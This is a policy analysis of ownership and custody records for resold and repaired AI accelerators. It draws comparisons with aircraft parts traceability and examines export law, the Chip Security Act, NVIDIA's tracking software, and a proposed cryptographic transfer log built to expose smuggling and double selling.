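Eight companies, including Airbus, Boeing, Safran and three large US airlines, formed the Aviation Supply Chain Integrity Coalition in February 2024. That October it published 13 recommendations, which include accrediting parts sellers, replacing paper release certificates with digital ones, and tracking parts and controlling scrap better. Five of the recommendations were meant to be in place within two years.

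GE Aerospace's *Aviation Coalition Report Shows Progress Implementing Recommendations to Prevent Unapproved Parts* (2025) summarises a survey of coalition members and others in the industry:

| Measure | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Use suppliers that meet voluntary accreditation standards | 90% |
| Have strengthened staff training, or are doing so | Nearly 90% |
| Have taken action towards digital certificates or other digital checks | 70% |
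| Intend to take such action in the coming years | 30% |

The survey probably overstates industry-wide progress, because coalition members had already endorsed the measures and "taken action towards" is easy to satisfy. The first part with a digital Form 8130-3, a battery for a Boeing 737, went from a Boeing service centre in Florida to Southwest Airlines only in October 2025, according to Aviation Week's *First Electronic 8130-3 Issued, Marking Digital Records Milestone*. Boeing planned to extend the system to all nine of its repair centres as the FAA authorised each one. GE Aerospace was preparing a tool that checks whether the person who signed a certificate exists, works for the firm and has authority to sign.

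Digital signatures would have stopped Zamora from editing other firms' certificates, but they wouldn't stop a dishonest seller from attaching a genuine certificate to the wrong bolt, because nothing on a bolt proves which bolt it is.

### How well the comparison holds

An accelerator has an advantage here, because its device key can tie a record to the hardware, whereas a serial number on a disk is only a mark in metal. Most of the other differences make an accurate record harder to get:

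| | Turbine disk | AI accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Repairers | Regulators approve them and audit their records | Usually no licence |
| Official checks | Regulators can inspect the records, and a part without a known status can't legally fly | No routine checks, and it runs without any record |
| What the buyer can test | Identity by a mark, remaining life not at all | Identity by its key, performance by running it |
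| New units each year | Perhaps tens of thousands | Millions |
| Buyer's interest in a true record | Strong | Varies, and may be negative |

Licensing helps aviation buyers identify whose signatures to trust. A repair shop that signs falsely can lose its approval, and with it the business. An independent accelerator workshop has no approval to lose, which is why buyers find it hard to decide whose delta certificates to accept. But licensing has limits even in aviation, because accreditation is voluntary for parts traders, and AOG was one. Brokers who resell accelerators are in much the same position.

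Data-centre accelerators and aircraft parts are both valuable enough to justify some paperwork. An accelerator typically costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a large engine disk can cost several times as much. They differ more in volume than in price. Manufacturers delivered 1,254 airliners in 2024, according to IATA. If each had two engines with about 20 life-limited parts, that makes roughly 50,000 new parts, and specialists can check many of their files by hand. Nobody could do that for millions of accelerators, so their records would have to be mostly automatic, which the device key makes feasible.

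The two records would also serve different purposes. The aviation record mainly covers how a part was used. IATA distinguishes this from "commercial trace", the history of who owned the part, and leaves most of that history out of its paper template. The entries name each airline that flew the disk but not necessarily the traders in between. Wear matters less for an accelerator, because a buyer can run it for a week and look for errors. An investigator looking for diverted chips needs to know who owned the hardware, where it was and when, including any months it spent in a broker's warehouse.

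The comparison is weakest on the buyer's own interest in the records. An airline needs a disk's history to fly it legally, protect its passengers and later resell it at a good price. TAP questioned its supplier's paperwork because a false certificate endangered TAP. Some accelerator buyers have similar motives. A leasing company or a bank that lends against the hardware would want to know that it isn't stolen and that the next buyer will accept it.

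A buyer of diverted accelerators wants genuine chips but has no use for a true account of how they reached the buyer. A complete custody record would only have been evidence against the people who inspected the relabelled baseboards in New Jersey. Such a buyer won't report a gap in the hardware's history and may pay extra for hardware that has one.

Market pressure could even make the problem worse. If honest buyers pay less for accelerators without a record, those machines also become cheaper for buyers who don't care about records, and an honest owner whose papers are missing might get the best offer from a smuggler. The discount does less harm in aviation, because an airline that ignores missing records risks having its aircraft grounded. Export officials have no comparable power over an accelerator that is already running in another country.

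## Rules and markets for returned and resold AI accelerators

Export officials can't order an accelerator out of service, but US export law still applies to it abroad, including when one foreign company sells it to another. The law covers repairs in much less detail, although operators of large fleets regularly send faulty accelerators back.

### Who handles used accelerators

Used accelerators come from cloud companies replacing old machines, leasing firms whose customers have returned equipment, and liquidators of failed businesses. Asset-recovery companies collect the accelerators, wipe them and resell them, often through brokers. Few of these companies publish how many accelerators they handle, so it's hard to tell how large the market is.

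Some accelerators may go back to the manufacturer even though they work. Faisal's *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (2026) relays a report by The Information that NVIDIA can reclaim a neocloud's chips if the data centre meant to house them falls behind schedule. Neoclouds are companies that buy GPUs and rent out their computing power. NVIDIA declined to comment and hasn't published the terms. If it sends reclaimed chips to a second customer, it has to correct its shipping record, or that customer will appear to hold diverted goods.

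How much identity a repair changes depends on how much hardware the technician swaps. In a typical server with eight accelerators on one baseboard:

| Level of repair | What the technician replaces | Device keys that leave the server |
|---|---|---|
| Component | A power part or connector on the board | None |
| Module | One accelerator | One |
| Baseboard | The board with all eight accelerators | Eight |
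| Whole server | Everything | Eight, plus the TPM's endorsement key |

A workshop can replace a faulty memory chip on a gaming card, but the main memory of most data-centre accelerators is in the same package as the processor, so a memory fault usually means replacing the module. NVIDIA's GB200 is even more integrated, with two GPUs and a central processor on one board.

Swapping a baseboard is quick, but it sends seven healthy accelerators to the depot along with the faulty one. The depot can test the healthy ones and fit them to other boards. They then have a return in their history even though they never failed, and they may end up with different owners.

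A second-hand buyer may not have the first owner's right to a warranty replacement. The server's maker often provides the warranty on the accelerators inside it, and the sales contract determines whether that warranty passes to a new owner. A buyer without a warranty has to find an independent workshop or buy another used part.

### Estimating the flow of returns

Meta published one of the best-known sets of failure figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days of training on 16,384 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions. It attributed 148 to faulty GPUs and 72 to the GPUs' main memory. Scaled up to 100,000 GPUs and a full year, these two categories come to:

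```
faulty GPUs = 148 × (100,000 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 6,100
GPU memory  =  72 × (100,000 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 3,000
total                                               ≈ 9,100
```

That is about nine faults a year for every hundred GPUs, but not every fault leads to a return. A technician can clear some faults by restarting the machine or resetting the GPU, and one bad GPU may cause several faults before it is removed. Meta didn't report how many GPUs it replaced, so the next table assumes different shares of faults that lead to replacement. Its last column assumes that every replacement involves a whole baseboard of eight GPUs.

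| Share of faults that lead to a replacement | Replacements a year | Device keys changed, by module | Device keys changed, by baseboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 910 | 910 | Up to 7,300 |
| 25% | 2,300 | 2,300 | Up to 18,000 |
| 50% | 4,500 | 4,500 | Up to 36,000 |

Even in the lowest row, an owner makes about 17 replacements a week, too many to explain to an inspector from memory. The choice between replacing modules and replacing baseboards affects the number of changed identities more than the failure rate does. Replacing the whole baseboard for one fault in ten changes more identities than replacing a single module for half of all faults.

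These figures are rough because Meta measured a new cluster of one accelerator model during one job, and failure rates change as hardware ages. Later models have different memory, power and cooling, so a fleet's own repair records would give a better estimate.

### Repair in China

US controls have also created a repair trade for accelerators that their manufacturer won't service. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small firms in Shenzhen were repairing NVIDIA chips that the United States had banned from sale to China, mainly H100s and A100s. One firm, which had a test room for 256 servers, said it could handle up to 500 AI chips a month. Another said it could handle up to 200, which gives the two firms a combined maximum of 8,400 a year.

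Repair volume isn't a measure of how many accelerators were smuggled into China, because Chinese companies bought A100s legally before the October 2022 controls, and those also break. But the H100 was never legal to sell in China without a licence, so its presence in ordinary repair shops is good evidence of some diversion.

NVIDIA told Reuters that only it and its approved partners could provide the service and support its products need. The Shenzhen firms evidently made at least some repairs, to circuit boards, fans and memory, without that help. Refusing to service smuggled chips therefore makes them more expensive to run but doesn't necessarily prevent their use.

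It also keeps the repairs out of the manufacturer's records. A repaired accelerator normally keeps its device key, so if it later leaves China and reaches an honest buyer, it will pass attestation. The manufacturer's record will show its first customer but no later sales or repairs.

### When a resale needs a licence

Once an item has been exported, US export law distinguishes between a re-export, which is a shipment from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer, which is a change in end user or end use within one foreign country. Neither requires a US seller, so a deal between two Malaysian companies can need US government permission.

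Since 19 November 2026, exporting, re-exporting or transferring advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil has usually required a US licence. The requirement comes from *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Department of Commerce office that runs export controls. The bureau chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The rule adds them to an existing list that includes China.

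The rule exempts chips going to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States. In return, the exporter, re-exporter or transferor has to report the transaction, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). For used accelerators, the definitions lead to roughly these results:

| Event | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| A Malaysian firm sells to another Malaysian firm | In-country transfer, needs a licence |
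| A Malaysian firm sells to a US company's Malaysian subsidiary | In-country transfer, exempt if the seller reports it |
| A Malaysian firm sends an accelerator to Singapore for repair | Re-export, needs a licence or an exception |
| A local workshop repairs it and returns it to the same user | Probably not a transfer, since the user and use stay the same |
| The owner sells it to a leasing company and rents it back | Probably not a transfer, for the same reason |

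In the last row, therefore, a change of legal owner and a transfer under export law do not coincide, much as a FIDO voucher's owner may not be the legal owner. Some transfers that need a licence are not sales, such as a new tenant taking over a whole server, and some sales need no licence, so a record that followed only sales or only licences would be incomplete.

The licence requirement should make resale through these countries more traceable, because an honest seller now has to tell the US government who the buyer is. It also raises the cost of small deals. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports a complaint from Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server supplier International Computer Concepts, about the burden on vetted customers in Malaysia. He was discussing new equipment, but a broker with eight used accelerators would have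 the same kind of paperwork and much less revenue to pay for it.

Another long-standing rule puts second-hand buyers at risk. Nobody may buy, sell, use, store or service an item while knowing that someone exported it illegally. This gives NVIDIA a legal reason, as well as a commercial one, to refuse to repair smuggled accelerators. But if firm C buys a used accelerator in good faith and later learns that it was smuggled, C may be unable to use or resell it lawfully. C might therefore prefer not to investigate the accelerator's history, although deliberate ignorance doesn't protect it, since export law also treats awareness that a violation is highly probable as knowledge. A system that asked buyers to check and report an accelerator's history would work better if the government gave honest buyers a way to bring any smuggled accelerators they found into legal compliance.

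### Replacing a faulty part abroad

A customer in Malaysia whose accelerator fails may not need a new licence for the replacement. Section 740.10 of the US export regulations contains an exception for one-for-one replacement parts, known as License Exception RPL. Its main conditions are that:

- somebody exported the original equipment legally and kept to the conditions of that export;
- each new part replaces one old part and isn't kept abroad as a spare for later;
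- the old part is either destroyed abroad or promptly returned to the supplier, or to a foreign firm the supplier effectively controls.

A companion provision covers whole defective units, but the replacement can't exceed the performance approved for the original, so a customer can't use a warranty claim to exchange an older accelerator for a faster, more tightly controlled one.

When the Commerce Department restricted licence exceptions for advanced AI chips in 2022 and 2023, it left this one available, so the exception appears to cover accelerators unless the original licence required a further licence for replacements. The November 2026 rule amends the same part of the regulations. Its official summary doesn't mention repairs, but a supplier should check the current wording before relying on the exception.

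Under the exception, false warranty claims like those that fooled Cisco and Microsoft are violations, because a claimant who never owned the failed accelerator has no legally exported original and nothing to return. But a supplier that sends the replacement first may not discover the fraud until the old part fails to arrive, and by then the new one is abroad.

Destroying the old part abroad is the weaker of the two ways to complete an exchange, because the supplier never sees the part, and a broken accelerator is worth money to a workshop that can repair it. The exception doesn't require anyone to read the old part's key, revoke its certificate or link the part to its replacement.

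### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing a law on accelerators that have already left the United States. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42–0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). In July 2026, lawmakers moved to put it and two other China-related bills into the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). The last senator whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). As of 4 December, the bill wasn't yet law and congressional leaders hadn't released the final text.

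The original version was simple. The Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip. The version Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), allows a year and lets the department choose among several "chip security mechanisms":

- periodic audits or inventories at the user's approved site;
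- periodic statements by a US company, or another firm the department considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks, in which a chip answers messages from a server at a known place;
- anything else that gives the department enough confidence that nobody has diverted the chip.

The requirement applies to chips that someone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. So it appears to cover used accelerators when they change hands, even if they first went abroad before the law existed. If an old model can't respond to location checks, its seller would presumably need an audit or a company's statement instead. The bill doesn't apply to chips inside the United States, so firms A, B and C could trade their server there without meeting the requirement. It also excludes hardware not designed or marketed for data centres, so most gaming cards would be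 exempt.

The enforcement clause matters most for custody. It would let the department verify who owns a chip and where it is, and keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. The department could demand the necessary information from anyone involved in a chip's design, manufacture, sale, distribution or export, among other activities. A reseller is clearly on that list, but a workshop that only repairs other people's accelerators isn't.

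This would be the first official register of accelerators by user, but the department "may" keep it and doesn't have to. The clause covers only the current user, so the department could overwrite each entry at the next sale. No provision gives prospective buyers access to the register.

The bill mentions repair in one place, where it requires a company that vouches for its own chips to keep secure control of their operation, repair and disposal. It qualifies "repair" with the words "to the extent such repair is conducted by or under the direct supervision of" the company. This could mean that the company answers only for repairs it carries out or supervises, or that it can't use outside workshops at all. Under the second reading, large US cloud companies would have good reason to stop using independent repairers abroad. The bill also doesn't define "disposal", which might mean scrapping,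 selling, or both.

The bill has no rule on refurbished accelerators or warranty replacements. It doesn't require anyone to link a failed chip to its replacement, record that a chip has been scrapped, or correct a mistaken entry. The MATCH Act, another bill going into the defence package, regulates the servicing of chipmaking machines. According to Faisal, firms such as ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China.

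These gaps could cause false alarms. The department may require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip hasn't been diverted. An accelerator in a broker's warehouse can't respond to a location check because it's switched off, and one in a repair depot may not work. The bill allows reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, but doesn't mention time to repair the accelerator or find a buyer. With around 900 replacements a year in a fleet of 100,000, the department would need a simple way for owners to report "in repair" or "in storage", and a way to verify those reports.

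*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) criticises the earlier March version of the Act for calling for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which might give an owner time to prepare. The alleged use of dummy servers in Southeast Asia suggests that this is a serious weakness. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects to the long deadlines. The June version may be weaker still in one respect, because it requires mechanisms only as far as the department's own recommendations to Congress support, whereas the March text required them "to the maximum extent practicable".

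Industry has disputed whether the location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could carry out the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). NVIDIA didn't respond to questions about Foster's account, but its later actions support it.

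### NVIDIA's tracking software and a change of owner

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free GPU-monitoring software. The software checks a GPU's identity and location, and NVIDIA says it already monitors more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, as Martin reported. NVIDIA will also keep inspecting products at customers' sites. It gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

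An accelerator's location is weak evidence of who owns it. Voltgrid News cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That may be enough to show that an accelerator has gone from Malaysia to China, but not that one company in Kuala Lumpur has sold it to another across the city. Such a sale is an in-country transfer and now normally needs a licence.

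The identity check could help with this if NVIDIA linked each device key to a customer's account. When B enrolled an accelerator that A had already enrolled, NVIDIA would see the change and could ask both firms about it. The announcement, as Martin described it, doesn't mention resale, and it isn't clear whether the requirement binds a second-hand buyer who has no contract with NVIDIA. If it doesn't, an accelerator that stops reporting might have failed, been sold legally or been smuggled, and NVIDIA would have to ask the last known owner what happened.

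## A custody record that follows an accelerator

Even if NVIDIA's monitoring software showed the company that an accelerator had changed hands, later buyers wouldn't see the change. Since 2023, researchers have proposed a more general register of AI chips and their owners. Most of them want to catch smugglers or verify future treaties on AI, so their proposals cover sales and inspections in some detail but barely mention repair.

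### Published proposals

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a chip-owner directory as part of a system for detecting large AI training runs that break agreed rules. An international consortium of governments would run it, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Tracking would begin at the chip factories, and if chips went missing on the way to their first owner, the last firm to hold them would be responsible. The directory would then need updating whenever an owner resold or damaged a chip. If one owner reported losing or destroying a large number of chips, the consortium could investigate. Inspectors would also check a random sample, partly to confirm that owners hadn't secretly sold their chips.

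*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommended that an existing agency, the US Bureau of Industry and Security, keep a register of exported chips. Owners would report when they resell, destroy or lose one. Every two weeks the bureau would choose chips at random, and their owners might have to post them to a nearby US trade office. As with the dummy servers, a small sample is enough. If smugglers have taken 10,000 of a million exported chips, 229 inspections give a 90% chance of catching at least one. CNAS estimated that a full programme would cost about $11 million a year. Some accelerators now share a board with other processors, which would make posting a chip awkward.

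CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) includes draft text for a simpler rule. The current owner would report each chip's serial number and new owner to the bureau, but only if more than 100 chips changed owner or location within three months and a foreign firm or site was involved. Loans and leases wouldn't count as changes of ownership.

That threshold could flag honest repairs and miss smugglers. A trip to a repair depot counts as a change of location. At the lowest replacement rate estimated earlier from Meta's figures, 910 a year per 100,000 GPUs, a foreign operator with more than about 44,000 GPUs would send back over 100 a quarter. But CNAS estimates from news reports that the average vendor of banned GPUs in China sells about 200 a year, so a smuggler supplying one vendor could stay below the threshold.

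*OHGOOD*, an undated proposal on the forum LessWrong for an international non-profit register, has the most detail on transfers. The buyer would have to confirm each one, because otherwise a seller could claim to have sold chips it still had. Chip developers would also pay a deposit of perhaps 5% of the price. The register would return this to the chip's current owner, for example in five yearly instalments. For a $40,000 accelerator, that would be $400 a year, which gives a second-hand buyer a modest reason to register.

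| Proposal | Who runs the register | Resale | Repair | Destruction or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | International consortium | Update the directory | Update it if a chip is damaged | Investigate large losses |
| CNAS, 2023 | US government | Owner reports | No separate entry | Owner reports |
| CNAS, 2025 | US government | Seller reports, above the threshold | Counts only as a change of location | "Declared lost" status, none for destruction |
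| *OHGOOD* | International non-profit | Buyer confirms, ideally seller too, within about seven days | No separate entry | Owner reports, large numbers may prompt an investigation |

Other researchers have extended the idea. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) suggests that resellers, as well as producers, should report transfers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adding each chip's declared use and audits by outside firms. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) places responsibility for a diverted chip on its latest recorded holder, which would give every seller a reason to record a sale promptly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates such registers as feasible in the near term. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) identifies unregistered chips as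 a remaining gap, though exploiting it would take large-scale smuggling or a secret factory.

### A transfer that both sides sign

None of the four proposals in the table specifies the cryptography for a sale or links a failed chip to its replacement. The design below is an inference from existing parts, and nobody has published it as a whole or tested it.

Each accelerator would have its own record, and each transfer would add an entry like this:

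```
device   = hash(device certificate)
previous = hash(latest entry for this device)
holder   = the buyer's public key
test     = the device's signed answer to a challenge, or "untested"
details  = date, and whether this is a sale, lease, return or exchange
```

The seller signs a release that names the buyer's key, then ships the hardware. The buyer installs the accelerator, tests its device key, and signs an acceptance that includes the device's response to the test. The seller remains the recorded holder until the buyer signs, so it has good reason to press a slow buyer to finish.

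The buyer could compute a fresh challenge from the sale itself:

```
challenge = hash(release + the log's latest top hash)
```

The top hash is a short value that summarises every entry in the shared log. Nobody can predict it, so the device must have answered after it appeared. The registration time sets the latest point at which the device could have answered. The answer cannot be reused for another sale.

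If the accelerator's root of trust allows the next owner to be specified, as OpenTitan's does, that owner's key could go into both the chip and the custody record. A Device Ownership Transfer unlock doesn't specify a buyer, so the record would identify the buyer instead.

A broker who never opens the boxes would enter "untested" in the record. *OHGOOD* makes a similar allowance, because intermediaries can't reasonably install every chip they sell. If the next buyer's test fails, the record shows which firms have held the accelerator since its last successful test, but not which of them swapped it.

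### A log that exposes double selling

Buyers need a shared log to stop a dealer from selling the same accelerator twice, because two signatures don't prevent it. The IETF has a general design for such a log, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust). *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes the design with software in mind but allows for statements about hardware.

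A party registers a signed statement by sending it to a transparency service. The service checks the signature, applies its registration policy, adds the statement to a log that it can't later edit unnoticed, and returns a receipt. Each statement has one signer, so a sale would need one statement from the seller releasing the accelerator and another from the buyer accepting it.

The receipt shows that the statement is in the log without making the buyer download the rest. One common method arranges the entries in a tree of hashes. In a log of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7, a checker with entry 7 does this:

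```
h7      = hash(entry 7)
pair67  = hash(h6 + h7)
half47  = hash(pair45 + pair67)
top     = hash(half03 + half47)
```

The receipt supplies `h6`, `pair45` (which covers entries 4 and 5) and `half03` (entries 0 to 3). If the result matches the top hash that the service signed, entry 7 is in the log. Changing any entry would change the top hash. The number of hashes in a receipt grows with the logarithm of the log's size, so a receipt from a log of a billion entries needs only about 30.

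For accelerators, the registration policy could be:

```
accept a release only if
    the current holder signed it
    it follows the latest entry for this device
    the device's record is still open
```

Birkholz and colleagues allow a policy to depend on the log's current state, so a service could enforce these rules, but they don't define such a policy. Suppose a dealer signs accelerator 101 over to both A and X. The service registers whichever release arrives first and rejects the other. The buyer named in the rejected release gets no receipt and should refuse to pay. A service without the rule would log both releases, and anyone comparing them would see the dealer's signature on both.

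This works only if both releases reach the same log. SCITT allows many independent services, so the dealer could register each sale with a different service. The manufacturer's opening entry would therefore have to name a single log for the accelerator. A buyer also has to check that log for the latest entry, because an old receipt stays valid after the accelerator is sold again.

SCITT is new. The IETF published its architecture in March 2026, and IETF's *SCRAPI* (2026), which specifies how software should submit statements and fetch receipts, was still a draft in May.

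### Closing the record of a scrapped unit

The holder of a scrapped accelerator would sign a closing entry, and the service would then accept no further releases. Another firm would add evidence, such as a reading of the chip's scrap state or a statement from someone who saw it crushed. A dead chip may be unreadable, so the log should distinguish "destroyed, with a witness" from "declared scrapped". If a depot later revives a chip that was only declared scrapped, a successful device test could reopen the record, and both the closing and reopening entries would remain.

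A missing accelerator needs a different entry, which suspends transfers until somebody finds it. Only the current holder could make this entry, so a seller couldn't report an accelerator stolen after selling it.

A version of the Chip Security Act hosted by the House Select Committee on China would require export licence holders to report credible information that a chip has been diverted or tampered with. The log could include these reports as signed warnings without changing the recorded holder.

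### The server example, entry by entry

Suppose the scheme exists when firm A buys its server with accelerators 101 to 108. For simplicity, one manufacturer makes the server and its accelerators, and runs the repair depot. Firm D eventually buys the repaired accelerator 105.

| Event | Accelerators | New entry | Signed by | Device test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | 101–108 and 377 | Record opened | Manufacturer | Passed at the factory |
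| Sale of the server | 101–108 | Manufacturer to A | Both | Passed |
| Failure | 105 | A returns it as faulty | A and the depot | No answer |
| Exchange | 377 | Manufacturer to A, replacing 105 | Both | Passed |
| Refurbishment | 105 | Power part replaced, owner's data wiped | Depot | Passed |
| Resale of the repaired unit | 105 | Manufacturer to D, as refurbished | Both | Passed |
| Sale to B | 101–104, 106–108 and 377 | A to B | Both | Untested |
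| Sale to C | The same eight | B to C | Both | Passed |

When accelerator 105 fails, it can't prove its identity, but A can still sign the return with its holder key. The depot opens the unit and compares its markings with the record. The depot can't be certain that A sent the right accelerator until the repaired unit passes the device test. If the depot had to replace the GPU itself, the repaired unit would have a new key. The depot would then close 105's record and open a new one, with an entry linking the two. The service would accept only one such link from each old key.

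C can see that the manufacturer supplied accelerator 377 to replace 105, which explains 377's later manufacturing date. A's delta certificate for the server should show the same change. Firm D can see that 105 once failed and that A no longer has any claim to it.

Now suppose B puts smuggled accelerator 900 in the server and sells 377 elsewhere. C's test finds 900's key, and the log lists another firm as its holder. The service won't register a release from B, so C discovers the problem before paying. B's story about an RMA exchange no longer helps, because the manufacturer would have had to sign the exchange.

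### Which frauds the record would stop

The record works best when somebody is trying to cheat an honest buyer or a warranty desk:

| Type of laundering | Prevents | Reveals later | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied identity | Sale of a fake to a buyer who tests it | A fake that a broker passed on untested | Dummies in a warehouse where nobody tests them |
| Identity left on a shell | Sale of the empty board to a buyer who tests it | The missing processor, if an honest buyer later tests it | The processor, if its buyer never registers it |
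| Exchange of a false unit for a true one | Claims by anyone but the recorded holder | A holder's dead fake, when the depot examines it | The real unit, if the holder sells it to a smuggler |
| False report of scrapping or loss | Registered resale of a unit with a closed record | A "scrapped" unit that later answers a test | A unit that goes to a smuggler, especially with a bribed witness |

May's warranty claims would have failed because they lacked the holder's signature. Sun and Xue's counterfeit phones would have been harder to stop if the group had also controlled the real phones whose numbers it used.

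Like the manufacturer's shipping record, the log would not have exposed the alleged Super Micro scheme by itself. But inspectors could have used it to choose a random sample of accelerators to check, and the company in Southeast Asia would have remained responsible for every accelerator it couldn't show them.

A smuggler's cooperative front company could sign a genuine release of accelerator 900 to B, and B could then sell it to C with a complete history. Every signature would be valid, even if an earlier shipment had broken export law. Birkholz and colleagues note that registration proves only who produced a statement. The record would still give investigators the names and dates.

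### Privacy and traceability

A public register would show rivals how many accelerators a cloud company had and when it was buying more. *OHGOOD* still recommends publishing the full register by default, because this would make computing power harder to hide and help outside researchers. It points out that lists of internet address ranges and nuclear reactors are already public. Its alternatives would restrict access to governments or approved organisations. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* suggests tracking only the types or quantities of chips that raise few concerns about individuals' privacy.

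The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could exploit the Act's tracking mechanisms to find chips in military and government systems. A register of exact addresses would be a similar target, so the register should probably record a country and a responsible firm instead.

SCITT also lets a service keep only hashes of the statements. A seller could then show the documents to a serious buyer, who would check them against the log. The hash has to include a random number, or a rival could guess the contents by hashing the names of likely buyers:

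```
public value = hash(document + random number)
```

Hiding the devices' identities would also stop outsiders from seeing that a holder had sold the same device twice. As a partial solution, every holder could use a new key for each accelerator, and the log could publish a hash of that key when the holder sells the accelerator. A repeated hash would expose a double sale without revealing the device or the firm. The seller would know the buyer's key, so it could tell when the buyer resold the accelerator, but it couldn't trace later sales.

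Investigators would still need to know which firm used which key, so somebody has to verify the firms' names, keep a list matching them to keys, and disclose an entry only under a legal order. The scheme's privacy depends on whoever keeps that list. This seems a reasonable compromise for resale, where a buyer needs the history of one accelerator and doesn't need to know who owns the others. It would not satisfy people who want the public to see who has large amounts of computing power.

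### Small firms, failed firms and old hardware

Small resellers could find this paperwork expensive. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips as long as such purchases remain a small part of the market. But eight accelerators make up a complete server, so a smuggler could stay exempt by buying many servers one at a time. Making registration cheap would be better. A broker's software could sign entries for a whole pallet at once, and SCITT lets a service add statements to its log in batches. Allowing "untested" entries would let the broker register hardware without unpacking it.

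If A becomes insolvent and its keys disappear, B can't get a signed release. A liquidator could show the service a court order and sign in A's place, much as engineering firms certify the records of failed airlines. If nobody represents the owner, the service could publish a notice, wait a few months for objections, and then accept a buyer with good purchase documents. In either case, the entry should state that the holder's signature is missing. Thieves would try to use the same procedure, so a successful device test can't be enough on its own.

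Accelerators sold before the scheme began have no entries. Their present holders could open records marked "first seen" by submitting a device test and whatever invoices they have. At first, smugglers could use the same process to launder the identities of diverted accelerators, so the service should compare each accelerator with the manufacturer's shipping record and ask about the sales in between. A missing invoice shouldn't stop an honest owner from registering, but the service must never treat a "first seen" record as proof that an accelerator wasn't diverted. After a deadline, the service could require stronger evidence for late registrations.

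### Who controls the log

The manufacturer would create each record but wouldn't have to approve later sales. If it also ran the log, it could refuse entries from independent repairers, which would give it the same kind of veto that it has over IETF vouchers. An independent non-profit would therefore be a better operator than a manufacturer, and would probably be more acceptable abroad than the US government.

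SCITT offers some protection against a biased operator. The service has to log its registration policy, so it can't change the rules unnoticed. Several parties can make conflicting statements about the same accelerator, and each buyer decides whom to believe. But a log doesn't show the statements its operator refused to register. Independent repairers would need either a right of appeal or a second log for repair entries, which don't need the one-successor rule.

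### Extracted keys

The design depends on device keys staying inside their chips. Shavit notes that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's attestation, but expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find.

A thief who copied accelerator 101's device key into another chip couldn't sell the clone through the log, because the thief wouldn't have the holder's key. A dishonest holder would have both keys and could sell the clone to C while keeping the original, and the log would show an ordinary sale. The log would reveal the fraud only if both chips were detected, for instance by answering location checks from different countries at the same time.

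A stolen certificate-signing key would be more dangerous, since the thief could invent any number of devices that appear genuine. The log would help if the manufacturer used a separate key to open records, because the invented devices would have no opening entries.

### Buyers outside the jurisdiction

Convergence Analysis' *Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy*, written before the 2024 US election, found no precedent for the United States requiring two foreign organisations to report transfers between them. It suggested that the US could deny firms access to American supply chains if they refused, but expected allies to object to such surveillance. The November 2026 export rule has since created a partial precedent by requiring sellers in several countries to report certain exempt transfers. US licences for chip sales to China also require exporters to document downstream users and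 restrict resale, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

A buyer of smuggled accelerators could still leave them unregistered. The record would end with the last firm that signed for them, so investigators would know whom to question but not where the hardware was.

Governments could go further by tying an accelerator's operation to the register. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that let a chip do a fixed amount of work. The chip then slows down or stops until its operator gets a new licence. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposes similar licences and notes that this scheme would need a way to track ownership. If renewal were limited to the recorded holder, a smuggled accelerator would become much less useful once its licence ran out.

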